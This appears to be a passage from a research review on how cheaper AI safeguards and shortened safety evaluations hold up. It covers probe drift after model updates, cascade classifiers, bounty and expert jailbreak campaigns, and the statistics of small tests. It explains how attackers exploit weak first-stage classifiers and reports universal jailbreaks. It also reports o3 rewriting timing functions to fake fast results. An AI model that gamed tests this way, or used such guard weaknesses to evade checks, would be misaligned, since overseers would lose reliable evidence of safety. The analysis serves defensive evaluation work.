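*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of probe on real updates to two language models. After quantisation, the median loss of AUC was between 0.002 and 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a developer who quantises the main model can probably keep the old probe after a brief check. Fine-tuning caused larger median losses, between 0.037 and 0.057, and left 13.75% of the fine-tuned cases with an AUC below 0.70. These losses matter, but they are much smaller than the 0.35 that Sahoo and colleagues found with artificial noise. Retraining the probes recovered a median of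 98% of the lost AUC, which suggests that the updated models still represented the relevant information, but in a different form.

AUC ignores the threshold, so a probe's false alarm rate can change after a model update even if its AUC doesn't. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and AUC stay the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed while replacing the model with a later public version. Across 18 comparisons, AUC changed by at most 0.0058. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them, fell by more than half in one, and stayed within a factor of two in the other seven.

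The worst case for users was the change from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-following version, which raised false alarms from 1.01% to 15.12%. The worst case for protection was an update from one instruction-following Mistral model to the next, where the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5% while AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. Most of the updates that doubled false alarms turned a base model into an instruction-following one, which is a larger step than many routine updates, but the second Mistral case shows that an ordinary new version can also halve detection.

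Repairing the AUC does not necessarily repair the threshold. Duan mapped the updated model's activations back towards the old ones without using new labels. Judged by AUC, this repaired all 111 degraded cases that needed it. When Shire and Kim tried one such map, AUC held up, but the false alarm rate was still off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case.

Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts worked better. In all nine cases in the first part of the study, it brought the average false alarm rate back to within 2% of its target (at most 1.02% for a 1% target). This repair also needs no new labels, but the probe may then catch fewer attacks than before. In the Mistral case with 15% false alarms, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update, 79.1% after it, and 35.1% after the threshold was reset.

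## Tests against attackers who adapt: Anthropic's cheaper classifiers

In the tests on long prompts and model updates, researchers decided in advance how to change the inputs. An attacker keeps changing a prompt until it gets past the guard, so a cheaper guard also needs testing against people trying to beat it. Anthropic has published fixed and adaptive tests of a series of guards whose cost fell sharply between 2025 and 2026. Attacks by paid participants in a bounty programme gave no sign that the cheapest guard protected less than the earlier ones, but they revealed too few weaknesses to show that it protected more. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for one of the cheaper versions.

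### The fixed test in 2025

Cunningham and colleagues trained both their cheap classifiers and the separate guards used for comparison on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for help with biological weapons. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts. About 4,000 were dangerous questions disguised in various ways, a few of which did not appear in training. The other 2,500 came from the red-teamers who had attacked Anthropic's first guards. The team scored each classifier by the share of harmful prompts it caught at false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

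| Classifier | Cost (% of main model) | Result on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1 | Worse than a separate guard costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1 | Between separate guards costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe with an added question | 3 | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| Last layer retrained | 4.25 | About level with a separate guard costing 25% |

The costs are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real designs of its models confidential.

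The first two probes have the same training and differ only in how they combine the token scores. The moving-average probe updates a running average in which the newest token counts for half:

average at token t = 0.5 × score at t + 0.5 × average at t − 1

It then uses the highest average reached anywhere in the prompt, much as DeepMind's rolling-window probe does.

A developer who relied on loss, one of the usual training metrics, would have rejected the retrained layer. On held-out prompts of the same kind as the training data, its loss was as high as that of much smaller guards, which did far worse on the test set. A convenient metric can therefore make a cheaper classifier look worse than it is, as well as better.

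Nobody had yet attacked these classifiers directly, and Cunningham and colleagues warned that developers would need adaptive tests before using them in practice.

Testing with a fixed set of attacks generally overstates a guard's robustness. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests and found that the two models stopped nearly all of the attacks that used a fixed disguise. Most of the successful attacks came from programs that revised each attempt based on the previous one.

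Anthropic's first classifiers showed the same gap between test scores and protection. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they stopped over 95% of jailbreaks on a fixed test, but that a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

### Why a cascade is only as good as its first stage

Cascades have a long history in machine learning, as Kramár and colleagues point out, but they are riskier when somebody is trying to fool them. The miss rate of a two-stage cascade is:

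system miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

Here m₁ is the share of attacks that the first stage dismisses as harmless, and m₂ is the share of the remaining attacks that the second stage misses. If m₁ is 2% and m₂ is 5%, the cascade misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9% of attacks. If the second stage alone would miss 5% of all attacks, the cascade appears to save a lot of compute while missing only 1.9 percentage points more.

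If an attacker learns to write prompts that the first stage misses 60% of the time, while the second stage alone would still miss only 5%, the cascade misses 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 62% of attacks. Even a perfect second stage would only reduce this to 60%, because the prompts that the first stage misses never reach it. This is why Cunningham and colleagues warn that a slightly weaker first stage could give an attacker a significant advantage.

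A developer could instead run both classifiers on everything and block whatever either one flags. An attacker would then have to fool both, and if the classifiers missed attacks independently, only 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%, of attacks would get through. But this saves no compute, and it blocks every harmless prompt that either classifier flags, while a cascade blocks only those that both flag.

Lowering the first stage's threshold makes it harder to fool, but reduces the compute saved because more harmless prompts go on to the second stage. With a full-sized second stage, the cascade uses 5.1% as much compute as the main model when 5% of harmless prompts go on, and 20.1% when 20% do.

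### Three new guards and their attackers

Anthropic then built three more guards and paid people to attack them, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026). Attackers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. Language models graded each answer against a checklist based on an unguarded model's answer. An attack succeeded on a question if its answer earned at least half the unguarded model's score. The team called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on at least six of the eight questions, and paid up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign.

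For comparison, the team built its own version of Anthropic's earlier system, in which one classifier checked the prompt and another checked only the answer. Further testing had shown that attackers could exploit this separation. Their methods often made the guarded model less capable, so its answers were less useful to them. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of advanced science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The difference suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

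The first new guard, the exchange classifier, checks the answer together with the prompt, in batches, as the main model writes. The team reused its existing prompt classifier for this without special training. Because that classifier was larger than the old guard for answers, the new system used 50% more computation.

The team then cut the cost with a two-stage cascade. The first stage, which cost about a third as much as the second, read every exchange and passed on roughly 10% of them. The cascade, a newer second-stage model and more efficient software together reduced the cost by a factor of 5.4. The updated second-stage classifier alone would have reduced it by a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. More than half of the reduction therefore came from running a full-strength classifier more efficiently, without a weaker model filtering its input.

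The first stage processed everything, so it accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation. The final system replaced it with a linear probe on the main model's activations. Such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a public model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

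| System | Relative compute | High-risk findings | Findings per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe-led system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

Anthropic says the probe-led system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for its first guards on a different model.

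### Why the probe and the classifier work well together

The probe-led system does not rely on the probe only to choose what the second stage reads. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks any request that scores above 0, and an attacker has disguised a request so well that the classifier gives it −2. If the probe still gives it 4, the final score is 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 2, or 1.3, and the system blocks it. The attacker has to lower the probe's score to about 1.6 before the request gets through.

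Combining scores in this way helps most when the two classifiers make different mistakes. The team tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work it had not used in training. It compared the Haiku classifier with the probe and with another separate classifier a third of Haiku's size. The probe's ranking of the exchanges differed more from Haiku's than the smaller classifier's did. Averaging the probe's scores with Haiku's stopped many more attacks than using either alone, while averaging the smaller classifier's scores with Haiku's brought only a modest gain.

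The probe and the separate text classifiers made different mistakes, probably because they work from different evidence. A separate classifier has only the text, which the attacker controls. The probe uses the guarded model's own activations, which partly reflect how that model has interpreted the text. The difference is more striking because the probe was trained on the verdicts of another text classifier.

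The advantage applies only to exchanges that reach the second stage. When the first stage only decides what to pass on, it is slightly worse for the two stages to make different mistakes. Suppose one stage would miss 2% of attacks and the other 5%. The cascade misses 5% if the 2% all fall within the 5%, and 7% if the two groups don't overlap.

These measurements also come from a fixed test. On its own, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly as few as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. A cascade of the two beat Haiku alone at a hundredth of the cost. The team chose the averaging weights on the same exchanges it used to measure the benefit, so the benefit is probably somewhat overstated. However, equal weights did almost as well.

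Cunningham and colleagues suspected in 2025 that probes might be easier to attack than separate guards. Anthropic's 2026 summary, by contrast, describes internal activations as much harder to manipulate than a model's output. Both views are plausible, and only a test with attackers who adapt can show which is right.

### Did protection improve as the cost fell?

Anthropic describes the probe-led system as substantially more robust than the original. It had the lowest rate of high-risk findings, though that rate is based on a single finding, and it cost 3.5% as much as the earlier system.

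An exact Poisson interval shows which underlying rates are compatible with so small a count. If λ is the number of findings we would expect on average, the lower limit is the value at which even one finding would be unlikely, and the upper limit is the value at which so few would be unlikely:

- Lower limit: 1 − e^−λ = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.025
- Upper limit: e^−λ × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57

Dividing by 198 gives an interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 findings per thousand attempts. The earlier system's 13 findings give an interval of 0.010 to 0.032, most of which falls within the first interval.

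Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so comparing the systems directly is more useful. The two systems had 14 findings between them, and the probe-led system received 22% of the attempts. If both were equally easy to break, we would expect about three of the findings to come from the probe-led system, with about a 15% chance of one or none. Including the two-stage cascade makes the evidence for a difference slightly stronger. The two cheaper systems together had 6 findings in 767,000 attempts, and a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 5.5% of the time.

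The results are better evidence against a large loss of protection. At the 95% limit, the probe-led system's rate of findings could be up to about 1.8 times the earlier system's. The comparison with the exchange classifier is much less certain, although the cheaper classifiers were developed from that more expensive one. The cheaper system had one finding in 198,000 attempts and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000, which is compatible with the cheaper system being anywhere from a hundred times harder to break to eleven times easier.

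No attacker found a universal jailbreak that got the probe-led system to answer all eight questions. Four of the 13 findings against the earlier system had done so. At the earlier system's rate per attempt, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 such jailbreaks on average, and none about 32% of the time.

These calculations treat each attempt as an independent trial, but one person may send thousands of closely related prompts, so the results look more certain than they are. Against the probe-led system, attackers made 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so many of the attempts must have involved little new thought. The count also depends on the guard, because the team included only people who had more than 5% of their prompts refused, a rule meant to exclude those using the free access for other purposes.

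The time needed to find an attack gives no clearer answer. The only high-risk finding against the probe-led system took 30 hours, and the team notes that the fastest such finding against each of the other three systems took less time. But with only one finding, 30 hours is also the probe-led system's average, and the two-stage cascade's average was higher, at 33 hours. The exchange classifier's one universal jailbreak took 100 hours. The attackers reported these times themselves.

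Other things changed along with the cost.

| System | Model it guarded | Classifiers | Bounty terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Haiku 3.5 for prompts, a smaller model for answers | Original |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | Haiku 3.5 | Original |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | A small internal model, then Haiku 4.5 | Revised |
| Probe-led system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A probe, then a probe and Haiku 4.5 together | Revised |

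The team argues, based on results from Sharma and colleagues, that the guarded model matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. This argument is weaker for the probe-led system, because its probe reads the guarded model's activations. The move from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 could also have improved protection enough to hide a loss caused by the cascade.

The new bounty terms could have raised or lowered the rate of findings. Attackers no longer used up credits, so they could send more careless attempts, which would lower it. They also received sample questions and grading checklists, and the team found that these improved their submissions. The top reward rose, rewards for less universal attacks fell, and four of the eight questions changed. The fairest comparison is between the two-stage cascade and the probe-led system, which had the same bounty terms and the same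 second-stage base model. Their rates, 0.0088 and 0.0051, are far too close to tell apart with six findings in all.

False alarms are a less likely explanation. The team set the exchange classifier, the cascade's second stage and the earlier system to each refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. All three newer systems refused less live traffic than the earlier one, so they did not simply block more of everything.

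### Experts outside the bounty

In 569,000 attempts during the bounty, nobody found a single strategy that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty measured only what its participants could do with the time and tools they had.

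Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government experts working with the company had already broken earlier versions of its guards. The experts, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of just blocking that attack.

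These testers had much more help than bounty participants. Anthropic gave them prototypes, unguarded versions of its models, documentation of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores for each attempt. At critical times, they were in daily contact with Anthropic's staff. Few criminals would have this access, so an ordinary attacker may not be able to repeat the testers' successes. Each success still shows that a weakness exists, and the developer may learn where to look before somebody finds it with less help.

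In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks that it believed was the first to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The method required no inside access, only information on whether the system had blocked each input. A bounty in which people mostly work by hand may therefore be a poor guide to how well a safeguard will withstand automated attacks.

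None of these outside tests compared a cheaper classifier with a more expensive one under the same conditions. The experts who broke the two-stage cascade might have broken the exchange classifier just as easily, in which case the cheaper design lost no protection.

### Later tests on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards of the same design, this time to keep the model from helping with cyberattacks. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic expected these safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

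The version that Anthropic launched did much better on a fixed test than on an adaptive one. When one outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests. But in a few hours, UK AISI's experts developed a jailbreak that got answers to single-turn requests about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

The safeguards did better against attempts to make the model carry out a whole operation, which is more useful to an attacker than single answers. After about two more days, the UK experts could sometimes get Fable 5 to complete several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. UK AISI called these results interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models, partly because the institute had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

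Other attackers had less success. By June 5, a public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. It produced no universal jailbreak and two jailbreaks for individual tasks, both among the simpler ones. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself produced none in 2,000 submissions. But Trajectory Labs, a specialist company, spent five days adapting an attack it had developed on an earlier version of the safeguards, and got a guarded model to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. Another company spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed.

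The public bounty was a weaker test of the safeguards than a real attack might be. Participants could not connect their own programs to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. They also attacked Claude Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, with similar safeguards that included a probe trained on Opus 4.8's activations. Anthropic lists all of these as limits on its confidence.

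Anthropic's own automated attacker had fewer restrictions. It could continue for up to 400 turns and go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of a set of short tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 under its normal safeguards, and 5% with Fable 5. This is strong evidence that the new safeguards made attacks harder than the older ones did. Anthropic did not run the same attacker against a more expensive version of the safeguards, so the results can't show whether the cheap first stage reduced Fable 5's protection.

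After the release, people disagreed about what counted as breaking the system. Within days, SecurityWeek reported that someone had publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, which Anthropic disputed. Amazon researchers then reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for more than two weeks.

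Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure comes from testing a known technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would stop an attacker who looked for a variation. On June 30, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

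The AI industry has no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. A shared scale would help compare cheap and expensive guards, because two guards may have the same number of known jailbreaks even if the jailbreaks get only borderline requests past one guard but get the most dangerous requests past the other.

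## Shortened evaluations: what a smaller test can no longer rule out

Developers can also save money on the tests themselves by using fewer prompts, trying each prompt fewer times, having a cheap automated judge grade the answers, or giving experts less time to attack the system. The loss of evidence is easy to overlook because a test that finds no failures has the same headline result whether it used 300 prompts or 3,000.

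### Fewer prompts

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share p of prompts of a certain kind. If the prompts are independent, the chance that n of them produce no harmful answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A clean test of 3,000 prompts therefore rules out harm rates above about 0.1%, while a clean test of 300 rules out only rates above about 1%.

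METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 1–2% of test cases, according to The Decoder. In one case, o3 rewrote the timing functions of a speed test so that its program appeared to run very fast. A test of only 50 cases would have contained no cheating 61% of the time at a 1% rate, and 36% of the time at a 2% rate.

Public safety benchmarks are often too small to catch rarer failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight widely used test sets, the largest of which had 2,100 items. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would almost always give at least one on AdvBench. A model that gives them 0.1% of the time would give none in 59% of runs.

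### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change somebody's mind. The evidential ceiling of a test is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a model is unsafe rather than acceptable, given a fixed budget. With a fixed list of prompts, a clean result is the most reassuring one possible, and it multiplies the odds by:

Λ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

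Here pᵤ is the harm rate of an unsafe model and pₛ is the harm rate of an acceptable one. A value of 1 means the result provides no evidence, and a value near 0 means it provides strong evidence of safety.

If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, and the unsafe and acceptable rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the unsafe one from 50% to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result gives a Λ of 0.07 and lowers the probability to 7%. At the lower rates, an unsafe model would produce on average only about 0.26 more harmful answers in 520 than an acceptable one, so finding none hardly distinguishes them.

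The table shows how many prompts a clean test needs when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one.

| Aim of the test | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Let an unsafe model pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
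| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the last row. Meeting that standard is easy for harms with a rate of 1%, but it soon becomes impractical for rarer ones. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical limit, and a clean result on that many prompts can't halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%. Nobody knows whether help with weapons of mass destruction falls below that rate, and Kaur does not assume that it does.

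A single harmful answer can be evidence for or against safety, depending on which rates are compared. At the lower pair of rates, one harmful answer in 520 multiplies the odds of the unsafe rate by 1.54, which makes it stronger evidence than a clean result. At the higher pair, one harmful answer points towards safety, because an unsafe model would have produced about five. A clean result also points towards safety, so it is less surprising that, as Kaur stresses, it is stronger evidence than a single failure at these higher rates.

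### Prompts that fail together

These calculations treat every prompt as an independent trial. But test designers often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that answers one version of a request is more likely to answer the others. In the extreme case, where all ten versions of each request always succeed or fail together, 3,000 prompts provide no more information than 300.

For less extreme cases, Kaur gives a standard correction:

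effective number of prompts = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly with a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the harm rate vary between families. Under that model, a clean test of 3,000 such prompts rules out harm rates above about 0.2%, twice the figure for independent prompts.

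A similar problem arises when a developer samples several answers to each prompt. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. If each prompt is one trial, the true rate is probably between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 answers, and did not report how many of those were harmful. As Kaur points out, users receive individual answers, so the rate per answer matters more to them, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

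Even a large set of independent prompts can put an upper bound on the harm rate only for prompts of the same kind. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

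### Fewer tries per prompt

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Suppose two models each give harmful answers on 1% of tries. Model A always answers the same 1% of harmful prompts and refuses the rest, while Model B has a 1% chance of answering any harmful prompt on each try. One try per prompt isn't enough to distinguish them. With 50 tries per prompt, an attacker still gets answers to only 1% of the prompts from Model A, but to 39% from Model B.

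Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar pattern in real models. They tested 100 harmful prompts on two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings, sampling 49 answers per prompt for each setting. Under nearly all the settings, about 20% of single tries succeeded. But the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over many tries.

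The team then sent each of 160 supposedly harmful prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the prompts, a judge marked at least one answer as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same prompts and model with one try each. The studies used different judges, and the 50-try test used a very high temperature, so the number of tries may not explain the whole difference.

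Models are also inconsistent on tasks unrelated to safety. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The best five models were right on 96–98% of single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. At least one of five models had failed the original prompt in each family during the exam's design, so the results probably exaggerate how often models fail on easy tasks in general. The same reasoning applies to refusals, where inconsistency helps an attacker who may need only one harmful answer.

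Ending each conversation after a single prompt saves money too, but such a test would miss the weaknesses that Cisco's multi-turn attacks exposed.

### Attack success rates that don't compare

A comparison between two attacks or two systems can be meaningless if the number of tries differs. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates can be compared fairly only if they estimate the same quantity and do so accurately.

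One study reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each prompt and counted as successful if any of them produced a harmful answer, while the older method had only one try. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the new method could have scored higher without being any better. Similarly, a developer who tested the original guard with 50 tries per prompt and the cheaper one with a single try could make the cheaper guard look safer than it is.

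The prompts can also be a poor measure of harm. One of the 160 prompts in the repetition experiment asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly did, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Some of the "successes" behind the 83% figure were therefore harmless.

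### Cheaper judges

Reading thousands of answers takes people a long time, so most large tests use an automated judge, which may be a language model or a simple search for certain phrases. Its mistakes change the measured attack success rate:

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, t is the share of harmful answers the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe systems and still make one look worse. The values of t and f below follow from the other figures in their example.

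| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers caught | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that two judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Cheaper safety training can change how a model words its refusals, so the same judge may be less accurate on the new version than on the original. A developer can check for this by having people grade a sample of answers from each version.

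When harms are rare, false alarms soon outnumber real failures. If a model gives 3 harmful answers in 3,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the judge will flag about 30 harmless answers. People can read 33 answers quickly. Missed failures cause more trouble, because nobody reads the answers that the judge passed. If the judge catches a share t of harmful answers, a clean test of n prompts rules out only rates above about 3/(n × t). With a judge that catches half of them, a clean test of 3,000 prompts rules out rates above about 0.2%, the same as 1,500 prompts with a perfect judge.

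### Small tests that preserve rankings

Some researchers shorten tests by choosing the prompts carefully. In *EffiEval*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) select questions that together activate as many different neurons as possible in a reference model, on the theory that these cover the widest range of abilities. They compared 17 models on four benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge. Using 5% of the questions, they ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full test did, with an average Kendall's τ above 0.9. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of models that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in the opposite order, so at 0.9, 95% of pairs are in the same order.

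The method preserved rankings better than scores. On a mathematics benchmark, 100 questions chosen by the method ranked models more accurately than 100 random questions (a τ of 0.96 versus 0.87), but their scores were off by more on average (4.1 percentage points versus 2.9). Wang and colleagues argue that tests don't need to preserve absolute scores, because these depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. That is reasonable for choosing between models, but not for a safety claim about one model, where an error of four points is forty times as large as a harm rate of 0.1%. Also, if a test of 3,000 prompts found no harmful responses, cutting it to 5% would leave 150 prompts, enough to rule out only harm rates above 2%.

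*N-GLARE* has the same limitation. It passes stored jailbreak conversations through a model without generating any answers, then measures how far the activations move away from those for ordinary conversations and how distinct they stay from those for an ideal refusal. Models with greater separation score as safer. Across more than 40 models, the ranking by these scores closely matched the ranking by average results from 21 red-teaming procedures with more than 7,000 test cases.

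The stored attacks can't adapt to a new model, so the method seems better suited to monitoring training. When the researchers trained a model to become safer or less safe, its activations usually changed a few steps before its refusals did, so a developer could treat that change as a warning to stop and run a full test.

### Less time for experts

*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the Financial Times story, reports that OpenAI had cut its testing periods from months to days, according to eight people familiar with the work. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, and quotes a current tester who called this reckless. METR had three weeks with o3 and suggested that even this was rather short, according to Nana Bianca's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

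OpenAI replied that automation had let it test faster without losing thoroughness. That is plausible for fixed prompts, since a computer can run 3,000 of them in hours, but less convincing for work that depends on experts learning how a particular system behaves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two weeks of experiments on how best to set up an AI agent for hacking tasks. The resulting agent did better than the institute's previous best one, although both used the same model. A tester with only a few days would probably have underestimated what the model could do.

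The institute also timed its experts' attacks on the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. On the older system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The newer one took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. A one-hour test would have exposed the older system's weakness but missed the newer one's. The roughly fortyfold difference comes from only two systems, and the institute found that progress was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a short test covering only biology could miss much weaker protection elsewhere.

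A version of the 3/n rule applies to expert time. If experts have the same chance of success in every hour and need m hours on average, the chance that they find nothing in T hours is e^(−T/m). That chance is 5% when m is about T/3. An unsuccessful 7-hour attack therefore rules out only average break times below about 2.3 hours. To show that a system holds out for 7 hours on average, experts would have to fail for about 21 hours. The rule is only approximate because experts learn as they go, so their chance of success isn't constant.

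Expert attacks can still be much more informative than a long list of prompts. Kaur extends the formula for a clean result to a whole campaign, in which an attacker keeps adapting. If a campaign would break an unsafe model with probability qᵤ and an acceptable one with probability qₛ, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by:

(1 − qᵤ) / (1 − qₛ)

Suppose a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure to break a model then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If unsafe models respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts, all with harmless responses, to provide as much evidence. If the campaign would instead break 85% of acceptable models, one failure multiplies the odds by only 0.67, and five failures provide slightly less evidence than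 one failure of the first campaign. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

A campaign therefore needs to separate good models from bad ones, and a high success rate alone doesn't show that it does. The UK institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so its experts' success is weak evidence of which systems are better protected. The time they need is more useful. For example, whether they succeeded within an hour would have separated the two systems the institute timed.

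To estimate qᵤ, a developer has to run the campaign against a model already known to be unsafe. Kaur reports that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. The probability for acceptable models, qₛ, is even harder to measure. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the reply to the previous one.

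Some outside testers have gained time and access since 2025. In June 2026, a US executive order created a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it to trusted partners. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, but said this level of oversight should not become permanent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked the government choosing the company's customers.

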